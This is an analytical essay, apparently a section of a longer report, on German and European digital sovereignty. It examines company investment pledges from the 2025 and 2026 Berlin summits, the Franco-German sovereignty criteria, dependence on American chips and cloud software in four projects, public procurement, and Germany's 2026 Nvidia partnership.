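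The initiative grew from 61 to 105 members by 1 October 2025, when the total reached 735 billion euros (GTAI, *German Business Initiative to Invest 735 Billion Euros*, 2025). Microsoft had joined the day before. If the first 61 members left their pledges unchanged, the 44 newcomers added an average of 2.4 billion euros each, and the next 42 added about 2.7 billion each. These increases may not represent additional investment, because companies of that size already have investment budgets. A company can join, report its existing budget and raise the total by billions without building anything extra.

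The economist Clemens Fuest, of the Ifo institute in Munich, called the initiative a "step in the right direction" but wondered whether it would last. The government was about to borrow and spend heavily, and companies might invest only while the state kept ordering. Siemens chief executive Roland Busch said the companies would press for faster approval of infrastructure projects and action on the labour shortage. They could cite a lack of progress on these demands as a reason to invest less.

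The argument about embarrassment applies to the individual pledges made at the Berlin summit but not to their total. Anyone can ask the Schwarz Group what has become of its 11 billion euros, and local journalists have visited the building site. The 12 billion total can't be followed up in this way because there is no official list of the companies behind it. If three of the eighteen partnerships ended, articles about the summit would still report the same figure. The government could easily have published a list of names, sums and dates, which would have made the pledges harder to forget.

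### SAP's 20 billion euros

Merz's total of 12 billion euros can't include all of SAP's plan to put more than 20 billion euros into sovereign cloud and AI, but it could include part of it. SAP's partnership with Mistral AI belongs to the initiative's package, and SAP's spending on it may be counted both in the 1 billion euros and in SAP's own 20 billion.

SAP's plan should be easier to check than the Berlin total because it comes from a single company that publishes audited accounts. But the accounts will help only if SAP reports this spending separately. A software company spends most of its development money on staff, and the same engineers may work on both the sovereign and ordinary versions of a product, so SAP would have to decide how much of their salaries to count.

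To judge whether any of the money is additional, an outsider would also need to know what period it covers and how much SAP had previously spent on the same purposes. That earlier spending was not zero, because SAP was already hosting AI models for its customers before the summit.

SAP is also a founding member of "Made for Germany", according to Deutsche Welle. Its spending in Germany by 2028 could therefore count towards that total too.

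### The investment summit of October 2026

The German government held its "Invest in Germany" summit in Berlin on 19 and 20 October 2026, with around 200 company heads, and this time gave slightly more information about the total. Economy minister Katherina Reiche put it at more than 225 billion euros and said it included only projects worth over 100 million. dpa noted in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Reiche* that it remained unclear which of the promises companies would have made without the summit. Merz later put the total at around 230 billion.

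The minimum size excludes small contracts that would only lengthen the list. It would have removed most of the eighteen partnerships from the November 2025 total, since they averaged only 56 million euros. Lübbenau would have remained, keeping the total at 11 billion or more. A minimum size therefore does not exclude old plans, which are often the largest.

The pledges cover periods that vary even more than in 2025. Amazon promised more than 16 billion euros for 2027 alone, while the Canadian asset manager Brookfield promised several tens of billions over five years. If Brookfield meant 30 billion, its pledge would be almost twice as large as Amazon's, but it would spend only 6 billion a year on average.

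Beckedahl found that the 16 billion was almost equal to Amazon's past annual spending in Germany. He calls the pledge a "Mogelpackung", a package that looks fuller than it is, and regards the money as the running costs of maintaining and expanding a monopoly.

The comparison is good evidence that the money is not additional, but weaker evidence that it is for running costs. A company that builds a new warehouse every year spends about the same amount each time, and each warehouse is still an investment. Amazon's pledge covers data centres, AI, satellite internet and logistics, which probably involve both investment and running costs. To settle the question, Amazon would have to show how much of the 16 billion goes into buildings and equipment and how much into wages, rent and electricity.

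Nvidia's contribution is a plan to take shares in four German start-ups, including Agile Robots and Reflex Aerospace. Buying shares counts as investment in the financial sense whether they are new or existing, but the start-up receives money to spend on machines or staff only if the shares are new. If Nvidia buys existing shares, the money goes to the earlier investor who sells them.

In *Merz wedelt mit Milliarden?*, the economist Maurice Höfgen (2026) applies the same criticism to the whole 230 billion euros. He describes the sum as a mixture of plans, announcements and declarations of intent that differ in timing and likelihood, and calls it political marketing. He contrasts it with the companies' financial surplus, the amount by which their income exceeds their spending. He puts this surplus at about 19 billion euros in 2025, rising to 86 billion in 2026 and 130 billion in 2027. Such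 growth in saving does not suggest that an investment boom is about to start. But the surplus also grows when profits rise faster than investment, and the figures for 2026 and 2027 are at least partly forecasts, so this doesn't prove that the promised projects will fail.

| | Berlin summit, November 2025 | SAP's plan | "Made for Germany" | Investment summit, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total in euros | over 12 billion | over 20 billion | 631 billion, later over 850 billion | about 230 billion |
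| Period | different for each pledge | depends on SAP's schedule | until 2028 | different for each pledge |
| Source of the total | Merz, without a breakdown | SAP | members' own reports | promises from companies to the government |
| Earlier plans included | yes, if Lübbenau is | unclear | yes | yes |
| Spending reported since | none for the total | none for this plan | over 200 billion for 2025 | too early |

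The totals overlap, so adding the four columns would produce a meaningless number. Rheinmetall, for example, is building a satellite factory in Neuss. The company is a founding member of "Made for Germany", and its joint venture with Iceye is probably among the eighteen partnerships. The cost of the factory could therefore be counted correctly, under each list's own rules, in the 631 billion, the initiative's 1 billion and Merz's 12 billion.

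Besides the 230 billion euros, Merz spoke at the October summit of 800 billion euros that companies wanted to invest in Germany, as ntv reported. He had used the same number for the "Made for Germany" initiative in an earlier speech, available from the German Federal Government. Nvidia and Microsoft belong to that initiative, and Merz or his government also named both in connection with the 230 billion. Adding the two sums would give more than a trillion euros but count some of the same projects twice.

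## How far the projects reduce dependence on suppliers outside Europe

The Schwarz Group could spend all 11 billion euros in Lübbenau and still rely on American companies for the most expensive equipment there. Outsiders therefore need criteria other than the amount spent to judge dependence. Germany and France published such criteria on 17 June 2026, at the opening of the VivaTech trade fair in Paris.

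### The Franco-German definition of 2026

Officials from the German digital ministry (BMDS), the Chancellery and the French economy ministry's directorate for business wrote the joint paper that accompanied BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026). They define digital sovereignty as the ability of the EU, a state, an authority or a private organisation to "develop, provide, use, adapt and control" digital technologies, including hardware, independently and securely. It also means having the final say over one's own processes. The definition has six dimensions.

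| Dimension | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Implementing and enforcing one's own conditions | top holding company based in the EU or, under certain conditions, in a trusted partner country; known owners and subcontractors; limits on foreign access to data |
| Designing, deploying and using technology | research, skilled staff, growth capital for start-ups, users who can help develop the product |
| Creating economic value | share of value created in the EU; location of employees, research and operational control |
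| Protecting data | safeguards against cyberattacks and foreign laws; the Commission is to set the standards for the most sensitive data |
| Replacing and connecting systems | open standards, modular design, exit plans, a change of provider at reasonable cost and speed |
| Resilient infrastructure | domestic control, enough data centres, several sources of components, secure energy |

The paper is not legally binding. It creates no duty to invest and sets no conditions on what private companies buy, although they may use it to examine their own dependencies. It is aimed mainly at the Commission and the other member states, which Germany and France hope to influence as they negotiate new EU laws.

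It also excludes defence and national security, so at least three of the seven known partnerships presented by the EU AI Champions Initiative are outside its scope. These include Rheinmetall's satellites, the project with the clearest results.

For civilian projects, the criteria leave a lot of room for judgement. Requirements should rise with risk, so a ministry's personnel files need more protection than a town's events calendar. Strengths in one dimension can make up for weaknesses in another, but the governments set no weights or pass mark. A data centre with a German owner and American chips could therefore pass or fail depending on which official assesses it.

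Much also depends on which countries count as trusted partners. The governments mean those that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law and meet basic data protection standards, but they published no list. If the United States qualifies, Microsoft and Nvidia may be acceptable suppliers for many purposes.

### Four projects, layer by layer

A project can be European in one layer and American in another. The table applies six checks to four of the projects announced around the summit.

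| Layer | Lübbenau | Delos Cloud and Bleu | SAP and Mistral AI | Nextcloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Schwarz Group (German) | SAP (German); Capgemini and Orange (French) | separate German and French companies | its employees (German company) |
| Applicable law | German and EU | German or French, and EU; Microsoft is under US law | German, French and EU | depends on where and by whom it is hosted |
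| Operator | STACKIT | Delos Cloud; Bleu | SAP, in the set-up announced | the customer or a host of its choice |
| Software | STACKIT's platform, plus the chip maker's software | Microsoft | SAP and Mistral AI | open source |
| Chips | supplier not public, almost certainly American | suppliers not public | not covered by SAP's description of the "stack" | whatever the host has installed |
| Capital | the group says it needs no state funding | the parent companies | SAP's shareholders; Mistral's European and American investors | customers' payments |

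The layers also differ in how quickly customers would be harmed if a supplier cut them off. If an American cloud provider closes an account, the customer can lose its systems within hours. An end to software updates becomes dangerous over weeks or months, and a ban on new chips over years. A project that removes only the risk of account closure still gives its customers time to react to the others.

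### Lübbenau

The Lübbenau data centre reduces dependence on suppliers outside Europe in its ownership and operation. Rolf Schumann, co-chief executive of Schwarz Digits, promised "secure and independent infrastructure", according to an AFP report carried by FOX 41 Yakima. A company that moves there from Amazon's cloud no longer relies on an American provider that Washington could order to cut off its access.

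US authorities might still be able to obtain the data in some cases. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, they can demand data from providers under American jurisdiction even if the servers are abroad. The Schwarz Group has Lidl stores in the United States, so an American court might try to pressure the group there. Whether the court could obtain STACKIT's data would depend on how separate the companies are, and a German owner at least has strong legal grounds to resist.

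The main remaining dependence is on chips from outside Europe. Schwarz Digits has not publicly named a GPU supplier, but the realistic candidates are Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD. Both are American and have their most advanced chips made in Taiwan. According to the Science Media Center's introduction to the expert statements in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia leads the market so clearly that many Chinese AI companies also use its chips.

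About 8.5 billion euros of the Lübbenau budget is for IT. If two thirds of that went on GPU servers, they would cost about 5.7 billion euros, more than half of the whole budget, and much of that money would go to suppliers outside Europe.

If the United States banned chip exports, the chips already in the building would keep working, but Schwarz could not fill the remaining halls or replace old equipment. Such restrictions are a realistic possibility. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited AI chip exports to most EU member states, though not to Germany or France. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

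Lübbenau is also too small to end Germany's need for computing power from abroad. Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer wrote in a consultation paper for the digital ministry that less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing capacity was in Germany. They expected France, Britain, India and the Gulf states to expand more ambitiously even if Germany built a gigafactory with 100,000 chips, as many as Lübbenau can hold.

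### Delos Cloud and Bleu

Delos Cloud and Bleu operate Microsoft's services separately from Microsoft. Their own employees run the data centres and control access to them, and the customer's contract is with a European company. This protects against a Microsoft employee looking at the data, an American order for Microsoft to hand over data it doesn't hold, and a sudden remote shutdown. The protection depends on how complete the separation is, so customers need to know whether Microsoft's engineers can ever log in, for example to repair a fault.

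Local operation doesn't protect against an end to updates. If the US government prohibited Microsoft from supplying European authorities, Delos Cloud's servers would still run at first, and officials could open their files. But Microsoft would keep fixing security flaws for its other customers. Attackers can compare a program before and after a fix to find the flaw, then use it against systems that never received the fix. Delos Cloud could disconnect services from the internet or block certain functions, but every month without updates would make the system harder to defend.

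Microsoft tried to address this worry in April 2025 by promising to store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them in an emergency. That helps only if the partners have engineers who can find and repair flaws in a huge program they did not write. The mutual assistance commitment between Delos Cloud and Bleu doesn't solve the problem either, because both would lose their updates on the same day.

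They would also need information about new attacks, and much of that comes from the United States. *The struggle for digital sovereignty (II)*, an article on the website German Foreign Policy, summarises an analysis by the German research institute SWP. American companies dominate the markets for antivirus software, firewalls and information about attackers, and the US government funds an important database of software flaws. The SWP's scenarios range from Washington cutting this funding to Washington using Europe's dependence to force concessions in foreign and defence policy.

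For an authority that already uses Microsoft, Delos Cloud or Bleu improves operation and data protection but not the choice of software. It may also make leaving Microsoft less likely, because officials who regard the familiar programs as safe enough have less reason to pay for a difficult move to other software.

### SAP and Mistral AI

The cooperation between SAP and Mistral AI is European in more layers, since SAP hosts the model on its own servers. A language model is also easier to keep than a cloud service, because it is essentially a very large file of numbers. If Mistral AI stopped delivering new versions, SAP's copy would keep working. It would gradually fall behind newer models but could still handle routine tasks such as sorting invoices.

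SAP's customers can replace Mistral AI more easily than they can replace SAP, because SAP offers dozens of other models, while changing ERP software can take a large organisation years. Replaceability matters for European suppliers too, and the cooperation does poorly on it because every AI function built into SAP's platform gives customers another reason to stay with SAP. This dependence is a serious concern if SAP raises its prices, but less so if the danger is pressure from Washington.

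Mistral has both European and American shareholders. The Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, led the financing round of September 2025 and became the largest shareholder with about 11 percent. The American investors include Nvidia and the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed and General Catalyst. They are minority shareholders and cannot simply order Mistral to stop serving a German ministry, but they share in its profits and will eventually want to sell their shares.

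A sale could quickly move a European AI company into ownership outside Europe, as happened in Germany when Aleph Alpha merged with Cohere. But France can block a foreign takeover of a company like Mistral AI, so its European ownership is fairly safe as long as a French government is willing to use that power.

General Catalyst, an American investment firm, leads the EU AI Champions Initiative and owns part of Mistral, one of its best-known members. Mistral's models are still French, but the stake means that some of the profits from "European champions" will go to American investors, and it shows how much these companies rely on foreign capital to grow.

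### Nextcloud

Nextcloud publishes its source code under a licence that allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it. A public authority can have experts check the code for backdoors, and it can keep using the program whatever happens to the company. If Nextcloud raised its prices or an American competitor bought it, another company could continue developing the latest published version.

Nextcloud began in 2016, when Frank Karlitschek and other developers left ownCloud, the company behind an earlier file-sharing program, and used its published code to start a competitor. Customers could switch to Nextcloud without learning an entirely new system.

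Continuing the software this way requires developers who know the code, and most of them probably work for Nextcloud. A town with two IT employees couldn't maintain the software alone. The right to change the code is therefore most useful when many authorities use the same program and can share the cost of a new supplier.

Customers can also install open-source software such as Nextcloud on servers rented from Amazon, which brings back the risk of a closed account and possibly of American access to data. Even servers that a public authority runs itself will normally contain American processors. Nextcloud still reduces dependence the most per euro spent among the four projects, because it replaces Microsoft's software and lets the customer choose the operator. This applies to office work, but not to training large AI models.

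### Blankertz's criticism and the replies

Blankertz, an economist at the anti-monopoly organisation Rebalance Now, doubts that choosing European suppliers addresses the real problem. Google, Amazon and Microsoft used investments to capture the cloud market, and Google alone has bought or invested in more than 6,000 companies. If one of the three has a stake in a start-up, it gains profits and knowledge when customers buy from that start-up.

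She extends the argument to computing power. A few days before the summit, the German government had celebrated a 5.5-billion-euro investment by Google in German data centres, and much of that money will probably pay for Nvidia chips. She also objects to the plan to develop the most advanced AI models in Europe, because she thinks it accepts a race on the American companies' terms and that trying to catch up will strengthen those companies further. She asks why European companies should behave any better than American ones if Europe weakens its rules and relies more on venture capital.

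The argument about ownership applies much more to some projects than to others. Nvidia owns shares in Mistral AI and makes the chips it needs, while the Schwarz Group and Nextcloud have no such investor. Each customer who moves from Microsoft to Nextcloud reduces Microsoft's revenue, and enough of them would reduce its market power, but the Berlin announcements are so far too small to have that effect.

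The governments say they want choice, not self-sufficiency. In their joint paper they reject protectionism and isolation and say that Europe must keep access to the best technology. At the summit, Wildberger spoke of "keeping the door open". Merz wanted sovereignty "where achievable" and did not want to exclude anyone who follows the rules, according to heise online's *Sovereignty Summit*.

Choice of supplier is a reasonable aim for office software, where Nextcloud and Microsoft compete. It helps little with AI chips, because there is no comparable European product. A government that wants choice there has to fund the development of an alternative, or at least make sure that its software runs on chips from more than one supplier.

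The governments also addressed market power. In another joint paper at the summit, they accused some cloud and AI companies of "predatory practices" and wanted to apply the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large platforms, to the cloud. The Commission opened three investigations into cloud services the same day. Blankertz welcomed this as a sensible first step but considers the law too narrow to break up the concentration alone. She suggests that regulators may also have to consider splitting up companies.

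Industry associations disagree among themselves. Bitkom (2026) considers anyone sovereign who has their own digital skills, can choose freely and can't be blackmailed. It asks for open standards, the ability to use several clouds and less bureaucracy, and says companies want less complexity more than they want subsidies. Bitkom's members include American technology companies, as Blankertz notes, so a call from Bitkom to exclude them would be surprising. Its definition is still strict, because a data centre that can get its chips from only one country is open to blackmail even if its owner chose them freely.

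Start-ups wanted more direct help. The day before the summit, France Digitale's *Joint Statement Franco-German Summit on Digital Sovereignty* called for a European preference in public procurement and easier cross-border mergers. Other European technology associations supported the statement.

### Public purchasing

Public orders matter because a good European product can still fail for lack of customers. Gaia-X, a project founded in 2019 to build decentralised European cloud infrastructure, struggled partly because many of its partners preferred American servers. Schwarz Digits faces a similar risk in Lübbenau, where it is building much more capacity than it currently sells.

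At the summit, Merz promised that the state would act as an "anchor customer", a large, reliable buyer whose orders allow a supplier to grow. He said the government couldn't dictate what companies buy, but they should consider who holds the "master key" to a product. Macron went further, wanting buyers to choose a European solution wherever one exists. He argued that only the EU fails to favour its own companies. Merz did not reject "Buy European" clauses and supported joint purchasing across borders.

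A modest shift in spending could make a big difference to a small supplier. If the German state moved 100 million euros of its yearly spending on Microsoft licences to Nextcloud, that would be twice the average annual amount of Nextcloud's investment programme. For the Schwarz Group, the same 100 million would be less than 0.1 percent of its revenue.

Blankertz reported after the summit that both governments had pledged to prefer SAP and Mistral AI products to American ones. In June 2026 the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, still cited the partnership's "first use cases" as proof that European AI could meet the needs of public offices. But by October the German government had no plans to buy from Mistral AI.

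Other German decisions were more favourable to European suppliers. Deutsche Telekom and SAP won the contract for the federal AI platform in an open tender, despite a complaint from Google. Their win shows that European companies can succeed without a formal preference. For office software, Merz promised in Berlin to introduce sovereign workplaces in the federal administration within three years, and parts of the Chancellery already used openDesk. But Merz left open whether the government would give up Microsoft Office, and until it does, openDesk may be an additional cost instead of a replacement.

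The purchasing rules had changed less than the speeches suggested by late 2026:

- In the EU, the Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026. Its main part is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which is to create a common framework for sovereign cloud and AI services. Parliament and the member states have to agree before it can bind a purchasing office.
- In Germany, the joint definition gives officials criteria they can use in a tender. It doesn't oblige them to do so, and any extra cost still needs approval in the budget. No general duty to prefer European digital products is known to have followed from the summit.
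- France had stricter rules before the summit. A law of May 2024 requires state bodies that put particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud to protect it from access by foreign authorities. This favours European operators but covers only some data. Macron's broader preference remained a political demand.

Trade law also limits what the governments can do. The EU and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which requires equal treatment of foreign bidders for the contracts it covers. A ministry can more easily require open standards, a workable exit plan and protection from foreign laws than require that the supplier be European. Such requirements may also target dependence more precisely, because they would exclude a European supplier that locks its customers in.

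### The partnership with Nvidia

On 19 October 2026, less than a year after the sovereignty summit, the German government signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots, machines and cars. The economy and research ministries signed it, according to EconoTimes' *Germany Seeks to Bring Smaller Firms Into NVIDIA Physical AI Plan* (2026). The partners want to "establish a state-of-the-art industrial AI ecosystem in Europe", as quoted in Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI*.

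The partnership is meant to combine Nvidia's technology with German industry's data and engineering knowledge. The German government named Nvidia's Nemotron and Cosmos model families as possible starting points for open models specialised in industrial tasks. It expected about a dozen German companies to take part, including Siemens, Audi and Black Forest Labs, according to *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026), published on Germany's official information portal. Smaller companies are to join through Plattform Industrie 4.0, an existing network of businesses, researchers and officials.

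Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit* that Merz asked these companies to "open your doors for AI to make use of your data" and called the data a real advantage for Germany. The terms of that use matter because a machine builder that trains an open model on its own servers can keep both the data and the finished model, but if the data or the improvements flow back to Nvidia, it helps a supplier that its competitors also use.

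The public announcements named neither a sum nor a timetable. Four days earlier, *Handelsblatt* had reported on a proposal for the partnership that involved hundreds of millions of euros in public money, with the government paying for model training in Deutsche Telekom's cloud. The declaration did not include that earlier plan. If the government follows it, much of the money will pay for the use of Nvidia equipment. Telekom's cloud in Munich uses Nvidia's GPUs as well as its networking and AI software, according to Nvidia. Deutsche Telekom's *for a sovereign germany* (2025) explains that SAP's platform for public institutions is to run on the same cloud.

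On 2 November, two weeks after the government signed the declaration, Merz took a very different tone. He called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" and said Germany should aim to develop and operate its own technology, from hardware to software, according to *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Germany also wants to quadruple its AI computing power by 2030, which it can hardly do with today's suppliers without buying many more American chips.

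Björn Ommer, who researches image-processing AI at LMU Munich, argues that Germany needs American chips now to have a chance of becoming independent later, because a country without powerful computers can't develop its own AI systems. For now, he thinks what matters is that Germany controls the operation, the data and the use. But he wants the cooperation to be a transitional step, with other hardware suppliers and German expertise growing alongside it. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, also finds the cooperation useful but warns against confusing it with technological sovereignty. He considers hundreds of millions of euros too little to build up European suppliers.

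Ommer's argument depends on that parallel work. Open models would help, because German companies could keep and adapt them if Nvidia changed its terms. They would help much less if the companies wrote all their software for Nvidia's chips, because they would have to rewrite and retest it to change supplier. The partners could reduce this risk by requiring every model to run on at least one other maker's hardware. No such requirement is publicly known, and the declaration's announced aims do not include developing European chips.
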